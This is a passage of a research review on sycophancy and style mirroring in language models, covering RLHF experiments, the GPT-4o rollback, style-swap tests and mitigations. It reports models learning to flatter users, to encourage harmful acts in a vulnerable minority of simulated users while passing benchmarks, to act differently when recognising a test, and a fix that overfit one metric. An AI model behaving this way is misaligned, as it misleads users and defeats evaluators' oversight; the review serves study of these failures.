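Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come closer to isolating the preference stage, though they study agreement and not style. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for Ouyang and colleagues' method.) They found that a model with both instruction tuning and preference training endorsed a user's false belief more often than the same model with instruction tuning alone.

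To see whether the reward was responsible, they examined publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, so the models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

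These scores predicted how selecting replies by reward would affect sycophancy. The researchers had an instruction-tuned model write several replies to each question and kept only the one the reward model scored highest. On questions where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic. On the other questions, it made sycophancy less likely. This is good evidence that optimising for a reward amplifies whatever bias the reward has, in either direction. A similar experiment could compare mirrored replies with plain ones instead of endorsements with corrections.

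Their theory uses the same optimal-policy formula as the earlier worked example, and it adds a complication: a kind of reply can win most of its comparisons and still become rarer. Suppose the mirrored replies to a prompt are all equally good, but one plain reply in ten contains an excellent suggestion. Raters choose the mirrored reply over an ordinary plain one 60% of the time, and over the excellent one only 1% of the time. Mirrored replies then win 54% of comparisons overall. The reward model, however, works with the logarithm of the odds. A 60% win rate counts as ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, and a 1% win rate as ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60, so the average advantage of mirrored replies is

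0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09.

Mirrored replies have a lower average reward than other replies, so even light training would reduce mirroring. A model may therefore not learn to mirror even if the preference data favor mirrored replies by a bare majority.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest two reasons raters might reward agreement. A rater may think a supportive reply is kinder, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief, so a reply that repeats it looks correct. Because of the second possibility, they predict that data will reward agreement more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, but they haven't tested this. Data collected this way may also reward matching the prompt's style more, if people like to read the style they write in.

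### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models wrote the users' messages and gave the ratings. Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

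In one setting, users discussed political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever position they took, however extreme. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model rarely encouraged them before training, but it learned to do so within a few rounds. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

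In the most relevant version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It could identify the 2% from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions differed in some other way.

Mirroring requires the same kind of learning, and a user's writing style is an easy cue to pick up. So a small group of raters who reward slang could teach a model to use slang with people who write like them, without changing how it talks to anyone else. In the earlier example, where one rater in ten always chose mirrored replies, training increased mirroring for everybody, but that happens only if nothing in the conversation distinguishes those raters from the rest.

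Standard tests would probably miss selective behaviour like this. Even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored about the same as before on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users rewarded it, the scores were no different from before.

Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can learn what pleases annotators on average but can't tailor a reply to one of them. They make an exception for annotators who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, since their messages reveal something about them.

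The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. The experiment shows what training can do with a given reward, but not how many real people would give that reward. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback is unrealistic in some settings and argue only that a small minority of real users might behave this way. They also wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models came from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after pretraining. Shapira and colleagues' before-and-after comparison has since partly answered this question for agreement.

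### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

People give higher ratings to an assistant that sides with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot affirmed what they had done. In the other two, people imagined being in a dilemma where most Reddit users had blamed the person describing it, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person.

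An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from the live conversations and one of the imagined dilemmas. In both, people rated the quality of affirming replies about 9% higher, trusted the affirming assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, the quality ratings differed by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The reported interval implies a d of about 0.33, close to the effect of friendliness on satisfaction in the embassy experiment. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the affirming chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time.

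The affirming chatbot also left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In this case approval was a poor guide to what was good for users, or at least for their relationships.

Cheng and colleagues partly separated the effect of agreement from that of style. In one of the imagined dilemmas, they varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like, independently of whether it took the user's side. People still preferred affirming replies after the researchers controlled for style. Style had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. An assistant can therefore gain approval by agreeing with its user without sounding like them.

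This study did not test mirroring, because the warm style was the same for everyone, whether or not it resembled their own writing, and each person saw only one kind of reply. The results support the idea that people reward validation, which can overlap with affective mirroring when the user is angry. They don't show whether people would have liked the affirming chatbot more if it had also adopted their anger.

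The researchers found the same tendency in products already on the market. Eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Approval could help explain these figures, but the study did not compare the models with their earlier versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

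An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a company making an assistant too eager to please. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had aimed to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

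OpenAI's second, more specific account, quoted at length by the programmer Simon Willison, said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes also "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

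This account fits the theory well. The developer gave users' approval more weight, and the assistant began to flatter them and reinforce their anger and other negative emotions. The tests before release also fit the theory. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good results in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Users therefore seem to have approved, at least in the short term, of the model that OpenAI later withdrew. But they were responding to the model as a whole, so the result doesn't show that they liked being mirrored.

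There were also unconfirmed reports that ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden text placed before each conversation, included an instruction to match the user's tone. Users generally learn about such instructions by getting a chatbot to recite them, and what it recites may be inaccurate. If the reports were right, this instruction, rather than the thumbs-up signal, could explain some of the mirroring.

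One incident can show that a change meant to please users can get through a large company's checks and produce a model that reinforces their moods. But because OpenAI introduced and removed several changes together, we can't tell from the incident which one was responsible. The company's explanation is informed, but it came within days from the people whose process had failed. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without the thumbs-up signal, keep everything else the same, including the system prompt, and measure how closely both versions followed their users' words and moods.

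## Tests that separate approval-seeking from useful adaptation

An assistant can get a high matching score by adapting usefully to the user, so the score alone doesn't show that it is seeking approval. If a ten-year-old asks why the sky is blue, a good answer uses short sentences and easy words, so it will resemble the question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that sycophancy can look just like politeness, empathy or rapport. Better detectors alone therefore can't determine which replies are faulty.

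A more informative test is to change the user's manner and see what else changes in the reply. A child and an adult should get the same explanation in different words. But if a gloomy user and a calm one describe the same problem and the assistant tells only the gloomy one that lying to the boss is fine, it has changed advice that should have stayed the same.

### The style-swap test

A researcher could run such a test on the deadline example in five steps:

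1. Write the request in neutral prose and list its facts and needs. The boss has moved the deadline to Friday, the user can't finish everything, and the user wants to know what to do and whether it is all right to claim that the file got corrupted.
2. Rewrite the request in several styles and moods without changing anything on the list. Combining two styles (slangy and formal) with two moods (calm and gloomy) gives four versions, enough to tell the effect of slang from the effect of gloom. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that all the versions ask for the same thing.
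3. Send each version to the assistant many times, always in a new conversation.
4. Score separately how far the reply's style, emotional tone, factual content, advice and verdict move from the reply to the neutral version. For the last three, it helps to reduce each reply to a plain list of claims and recommendations first, so that slang can't influence the scorer.
5. Compare these scores with the differences between replies to the same message, since an assistant's replies vary even when the message doesn't.

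The scores below are made up. They run from 0 (no change) to 10 (completely different).

| Part of the reply | Neutral message sent again | Model A, slangy and gloomy message | Model B, slangy and gloomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Emotional tone | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Factual content | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advice | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Verdict on the lie | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Model A advises both the slangy user and the neutral one against the lie, writing "nah dont, he'll just ask for the file lol" to the first and answering the second politely. Its style shifts a lot, but harmlessly. Model B keeps a fairly even style but tells the gloomy user that the lie is understandable. A study that measured only language style matching would probably identify Model A as the problem.

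The test can't show whether Model A's slang is useful. To find out, researchers would have to give some users advice that matches their style and others advice that doesn't, then compare which group understood it better or acted on it sooner. The test also can't show why either model behaves as it does, which would require experiments on training.

### Replies with and without the user's history

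Jain and colleagues ran a comparison of this general kind, but they varied what the assistant knew about the user rather than how the user wrote. For two weeks, 38 students from 11 US colleges asked a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted a reply as agreement sycophancy if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no hint in it that the user had done anything wrong.

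| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

Some of these increases are large, but they may have little to do with mirroring a particular person. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profiles. Long conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models tested, a better grasp of the student's personality made no significant difference.

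The results for perspective sycophancy, or excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, look more like adaptation to the individual. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on US political topics with and without the student's history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views, from 1 to 4. History alone made no significant difference, but explanations were rated closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views more accurately. Each extra point of accuracy, on a five-point scale, was associated with a rating 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT-4.1 Mini. The ratings don't show whether the explanations themselves also became less accurate. Jain and colleagues didn't measure mirroring of style, tone or emotion, which they leave to later research.

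Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used stricter controls. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim didn't deserve it. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. A long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement, unlike the unrelated conversations in the earlier study.

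### Changing only the user's mood

Several researchers have held a question constant and changed only the emotion around it. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before questions from six standard tests, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. The accuracy of the three models they tested usually changed very little, though it varied more on social questions. On medical questions, replacing "I am sad" with "I am extremely sad" made only a modest difference. The direction of the effect may depend on the model. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts, while the smaller Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate ones.

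Experiments like these cover the factual part of a style-swap test. They can't show whether a model adopts the user's mood, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't express one.

Training a model to sound warmer can make its accuracy depend more on the user's mood. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. On ordinary questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness didn't significantly change it. Two models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so the warmth was probably responsible. The study shows that training aimed only at a model's manner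 can change its accuracy, which is a good reason to score the two separately. It isn't evidence that mirroring causes errors, because the warm models learned to be warm with everyone, and they learned it from examples rather than ratings.

In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) gave GPT-4 neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions. Only 11.5% of its answers to the negative versions were themselves negative, which Bardol calls an "emotional rebound". These results reflect agreement more than mood, for two reasons. The negative version of "Does coffee improve concentration?" was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?", which changes the user's opinion as well as their tone. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, based on whether they took an affirmative or negative position. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations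 Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) offers better evidence of a rebound. When Google's Gemma responded to or continued Reddit comments that expressed anger, disgust, fear or sadness, its text often turned neutral or even positive. This fits the GPT-4 conversations that Heffner and colleagues analysed.

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to a style-swap test. The researchers gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. The user sounded confident, unsure or distressed in some versions, and asked for reassurance or an independent judgement in others. Their ideal is a model that is "responsive in tone but stable in its core judgment".

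A user's distress changed the models' judgements much less than a request for reassurance did. In a check on part of the data, when Reddit had blamed the user, asking for reassurance raised the share of verdicts in the user's favour by 15 points, while distress raised it by 5. On statements that rested on unsupported assumptions, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22 points, and distress had almost no effect.

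Huang and colleagues summarise a model's stability as the share of pairs of versions that get different judgements. Eight versions make 28 pairs. If only the request for reassurance changes the judgement, that version differs from each of the other seven, so the score is 7/28, or 0.25. A model that always sides with the user scores 0, as does a model that never does, so the score is hard to interpret without the model's usual rate of agreement. They also didn't score the tone of the replies, so the "responsive in tone" half of their ideal remains untested.

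In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) phrased 300 relationship problems as statements, conditionals, questions and commands. They found that grammatical form had no systematic effect on social sycophancy in GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Wording that assumed the user was right mattered more. The project was small and student-led, but its result agrees with that of Huang and colleagues. What a message asks for or implies seems to affect the verdict more than its grammatical form does.

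Mood can also change what a person needs. Someone who writes that they can't cope may need a shorter plan than a calm user, or may need to be asked whether they are safe. Researchers should decide before the test which changes in advice a mood would justify. A low mood might justify advising the user to ask for more time, but it doesn't make the story about the corrupted file true.

### Telling the same conflict from both sides

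*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, and the people in 22%. The difference doesn't show how much validation is too much, because strangers on the internet may be harsher than a good adviser.

Another part of the benchmark needs no human answers for comparison. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

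A model may side with both people in a conflict because it is lenient with everyone, not just the user. A model that cleared 69% of people at random would clear both sides in about 48% of conflicts (0.69 × 0.69). Telling the story in the third person, so that neither party is the user, helps separate leniency from approval-seeking. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the rate fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and hardly changed for two Llama models. Much of what the benchmark measures as moral sycophancy may therefore be general leniency, although models sometimes still answered as if the user were the person in the story.

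Automated rewriting can introduce errors. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 points. A style-swap test that used a language model for its rewrites could have the same problem, since a slangy version could easily omit a fact that the advice depends on.

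Another test swaps the user's opinion. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives each of 30 tasks two opening messages that lean in opposite directions, then uses a language model to rate how far the chatbot agrees. By these ratings, newer models were not substantially more sycophantic than older ones.

### Testing whether approval is the cause

To find out whether approval taught a model to mirror, a developer could run the style-swap test on copies saved at the end of pretraining, at the end of instruction tuning, and at several points during preference training. If approval is the cause, mirroring should increase during preference training, and increase more when the reward favours it. Blevins and colleagues compared pretrained and finished models, but not the copies in between.

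Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment on endorsement in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversation with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. The copies' training differed only in the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, which ranged from none to half. They then tested the copies on 1,000 Reddit posts.

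The starting model endorsed 34% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed. Copies trained without validation-seeking users stayed at 34–36%. Endorsement rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 points added to the share of such users. In the copies where validation-seeking users made up half of the users, endorsement had reached 40–42% by step 30 of 100. Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the change, at least with simulated users.

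The trained models endorsed everyone more readily, including people who asked to be told if they were wrong. During training, the opening message rarely showed who wanted validation. When users stated their goal, the model mostly learned to endorse those who wanted validation. A user's writing style is as visible as a stated goal, so training that rewarded mirroring would probably also teach the model to respond differently to different users.

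ELEPHANT's validation score did not detect the change at all, because it counted most warm replies as validating, even those that also pointed out what the poster had done wrong. If Zhang and colleagues hadn't scored the verdict separately from the warmth, they would have concluded that training had no effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a similar build-up when a language model provided the reward. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. They chose values likely to favour sycophancy, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate what happens in ordinary training.

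Testing the reward model directly takes less work. The researcher writes a mirrored and a neutral version of the same reply, keeping the content the same, and has the reward model score both. Similar methods exist for other features. *DynaCF* (2026) removes distinctive tone, formatting or length from the preferred reply and checks whether the reward model still scores it higher. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one.

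A test for mirroring must vary the style of the user's message as well as the reply's. Otherwise, a general preference for casual replies could be mistaken for a preference for replies that match the user's style. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to replies that give the same advice.

| User's message | Casual reply | Formal reply | Advantage of casual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
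| Formal | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The average advantage is −0.1, so this reward model generally scores casual replies slightly lower. The reward for matching is half the difference between the two advantages, (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. By the formula that converts scores into choices, a lead of 0.2 means winning 55% of comparisons, the same as in the earlier worked example.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, also varies both the request and the reply. It answers a request in four styles and then rewrites the request so that only one of them fits. But the rewritten requests describe a situation that calls for a style, such as a particular reader or task, so a reward model that does well on the benchmark has learned useful adaptation. No published probe appears to have tested whether reward models favour replies that resemble the user's own writing.

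One test would have people write messages and choose between replies that mirror their style and neutral ones, then make the same choice for messages by strangers who write in a similar style. If they preferred mirroring equally in both cases, they would just like reading that style. A stronger preference in their own conversations would suggest that they like being copied.

Existing preference data allow only a rough version of this test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The prompts, replies and instructions also differed between the collections, so we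 can't attribute these gaps to differences between the raters.

### Biased judges, recognised tests and internal readings

Most of these studies use language models as judges, which can distort the results. Choi and colleagues compared automated scores with their own and found that Gemini 3 Flash labelled replies as accepting the user's framing more often than people did, by up to 50 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini's scores matched people's more closely on its own replies than on Gemini's. Choi and colleagues call this self-preference, though closer agreement with people is not in itself favouritism. A judge in a style-swap test might also rate sensible advice lower because it contains slang.

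Human judges don't solve the problem entirely. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), excitement, one component of perceived sycophancy, was associated with favourable impressions of the assistant, but obsequiousness, another component, was not. Perceived sycophancy was also associated with perceived empathy. A single overall rating could therefore hide what people like and what they object to.

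A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. It might recognise one that uses Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" posts, because researchers have used them many times and few real users ask for a one-word verdict. A model could judge those posts independently and still side with users in ordinary conversations. The style-swap test is slightly harder to recognise because each conversation contains only one version, which doesn't reveal the comparison. Rewriting recent private messages, with the senders' permission, would make it harder still.

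Researchers can also look for patterns in a model's internal activity, which might reveal an effort to please that isn't visible in its reply. But sycophancy may not correspond to a single pattern. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours inside the model. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly when they are asked neutrally, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

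The available internal readings also concern opinions more than style. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a scale that runs from disputing the user's premise to adopting it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports a "Mirroring" score, but this measures how far the user's view shifts the model's position. In that study, after two models were retrained using internal readings, the larger one improved on several sycophancy tests and the smaller one got worse.

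As of late 2026, the results are too mixed for researchers to rely on such readings alone. They could use the readings to find replies that suggest a model is trying to please, but they would still have to check whether the advice changes with the user's style or mood.

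## Ways to limit approval-seeking mirroring

If a style-swap test shows that an assistant gives gloomy users worse advice than calm ones, its developer can change the written rules behind its training, the reward, the model or the product around it. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on agreement with users' opinions, so the evidence that they would work on copied slang or gloom is indirect.

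### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, plays "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, and to avoid flattery and any engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest.

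These rules concern agreement, flattery and engagement, and they still allow some mirroring. An assistant could answer slang with slang and still follow them, as long as it gave the same advice it would have given otherwise. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that OpenAI also trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. Whoever applies the rules in training still has to distinguish warmth from flattery.

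The effect of these rules is unclear. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. But these figures cover the whole Spec, and the newer model differs in many other ways, so the results don't show that a rule against sycophancy reduced it.

### Whose ratings count, and when

A developer can give less weight to ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. An outside rater may like slang, but isn't the one being copied. In the earlier worked example, a 55% preference for mirrored replies raised their share from 30% to 76% (with β = 0.1). If users have that preference, outside raters have none, and the developer weights the two rewards equally, the share still rises to about 54%. To hold it to about 34%, the developer would have to reduce the weight on users' ratings to a tenth of the total.

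Outside raters have drawbacks too. They might mark down a reply for a nickname that the user's whole team uses, and they can also favour agreement.

Another option is to ask users a week later whether the reply helped. For example, a user who is about to miss a deadline might plan to tell their boss that the file was corrupted. They might enjoy hearing that the story is fine, then regret it when the boss asks for the file, which would be too late to affect an immediate rating.

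However, waiting may not be enough. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming chatbot left people more convinced that they were right, and someone who still believes that a week later may rate the reply highly. Many users would also ignore the question, and the outcome would depend on the boss as well as the advice.

### Penalising the echo

The developer could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply resembles the user's message. In the worked example, the preference for mirrored replies was worth 0.2 on the reward scale, so a penalty of 0.2 would cancel it and leave the share at 30%. A penalty of 0.4 would reduce the share to about 5%. The assistant might then avoid the user's words even when they were the right ones, such as the name of a machine part. To set the penalty correctly, the developer would first have to measure how strong the preference is.

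A penalty on shared words can also remove the echo while still rewarding the assistant for pleasing the user. An assistant could take the user's side by echoing their wording ("ngl your boss deserves it") or by using different words ("After the way he has treated you, a small excuse is understandable"). Suppose users reward both replies equally, by 0.2, and the developer subtracts 0.4 only from replies that share the user's words. With β = 0.1, training would have these effects.

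| Kind of reply | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice in neutral words | 60% | 17% | 29% |
| Takes the user's side, echoing their words | 20% | 42% | 1% |
| Takes the user's side in other words | 20% | 42% | 70% |

With the penalty, about 71% of replies would still take the user's side, compared with 83% without it, even though a measure of shared words would make the problem look almost solved.

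Real training can go wrong in a similar way when it targets a single measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that fix common faults in language models. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and the researchers scored the team on only one test. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on a second test of the same fault and made the model worse on a third.

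### Paired examples

A developer can train the model to give the same advice however the user writes, instead of penalising style. The training data would include the same request in slangy, formal, gloomy and calm versions, with target replies that give the same advice but could word it differently. To correct a reward model, the developer would add pairs of replies that differ only in how closely they resemble the user's message, and label them as ties.

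This approach has worked to some extent on opinions. According to a research proposal that Chen and colleagues reproduce, Irpan and others tested it in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained the model to answer a prompt containing pressure as it had answered the prompt without the pressure. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

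The pairs need to include cases where the user is right, or where mood should affect the advice. Otherwise the model may learn to contradict people or ignore their feelings. The agents' best method against deception avoided a similar problem by pairing otherwise identical prompts, one with a true statement and one with a false one. The model had to learn to accept the true statement and correct the false one.

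Consistency training also preserves whatever the model already does. If the model tells calm users that lying to the boss is fine, the training will teach it to tell everyone the same thing. Chen and colleagues cite research in which consistency training reinforced bad tendencies.

### Steering the model from inside

A developer can also act on the model's internal activity. While a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Chen, Arditi and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, as a way to find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can then monitor how far the model has moved in that direction or push it back:

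h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the vector and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They can also add the vector during training, so that the model doesn't need to move in that direction by itself to fit the data. When they remove the vector afterwards, the model should have less of the trait than ordinary training would have given it.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, would also reduce sycophancy. They used philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. For comparison, they built another vector from about 2,000 labelled pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

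On Gemma 2 27B, about 60% of answers were initially sycophantic. The purpose-built vector reduced this rate by 8.9 percentage points and the sceptic vector by 9.6, leaving it near 50%, the rate expected from random choice. On Qwen 3 32B, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

The side effects of steering matter for mirroring. When Kelkar and colleagues asked Qwen about eight true and eight false factual claims, it answered all 16 correctly both with and without the sceptic vector, but the vector changed its manner. When told that water is an element, the unsteered model politely explained that it is a compound, while the steered one began with "I must respectfully disagree". Pushing too hard with another role vector made Qwen repeat the same phrase over and over. To limit copied slang, researchers would need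 to build a vector from mirrored and plain replies with the same content, then check that it hadn't made the model stiff with everyone.

### Methods found by automated researchers

Chen and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as their agents. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan its next attempt. For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers scored on three tests: whether it changes factual answers to suit the user, praises work more when the user likes it, and sides with people whom Reddit readers had blamed.

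A method's score on each test is the share of the gap to perfection that it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that fails any one test scores poorly overall. In three more runs, the researchers restricted what the agents could do.

| What the agents could use | Overall gap closed | Gap closed, feedback on work | Gap closed, Reddit conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
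| Imitation of existing public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The best method combined steering with training. It steered a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction, then trained the original to match that copy, so that users would benefit without steering at runtime. The method greatly reduced unearned praise but, judging by the scores, closed less than 10% of the gap on factual answers. A developer who tested only praise would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

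The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on a larger model. They beat the ideas of experienced human researchers, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

An assistant can become less eager to please by becoming less helpful, which developers don't want. Models got worse at following exact instructions in all ten of the main runs, one for each fault. The researchers would have rejected a method for a clear loss of ability, but their checks could miss drops of up to about 11 points. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another closed 65%, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests.

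In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The model trained on them scored 65% across the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that small amounts of well-chosen data can matter even in large models. However, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that no training fix for sycophancy is yet established, because models have become sycophantic even when developers filtered the training data carefully.

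### A stable voice and visible settings

Some remedies don't require retraining the model. A product can have a clear, friendly default voice and let users choose another, such as casual or formal, from a visible menu. The assistant would then match a style because the user asked for it, and the user could switch that style off. People may also prefer a stable default to constant adjustment, since Brandt and Wang's participants were more satisfied with the companion whose instructions stayed fixed.

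Choosing a style can change the facts an assistant gives, though it shouldn't. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction to be warmer, as a product might when a user picks a "warm" setting. When users stated mistaken beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points for Qwen 32B and up to 12 for Llama 70B, though the effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training models to be warmer.

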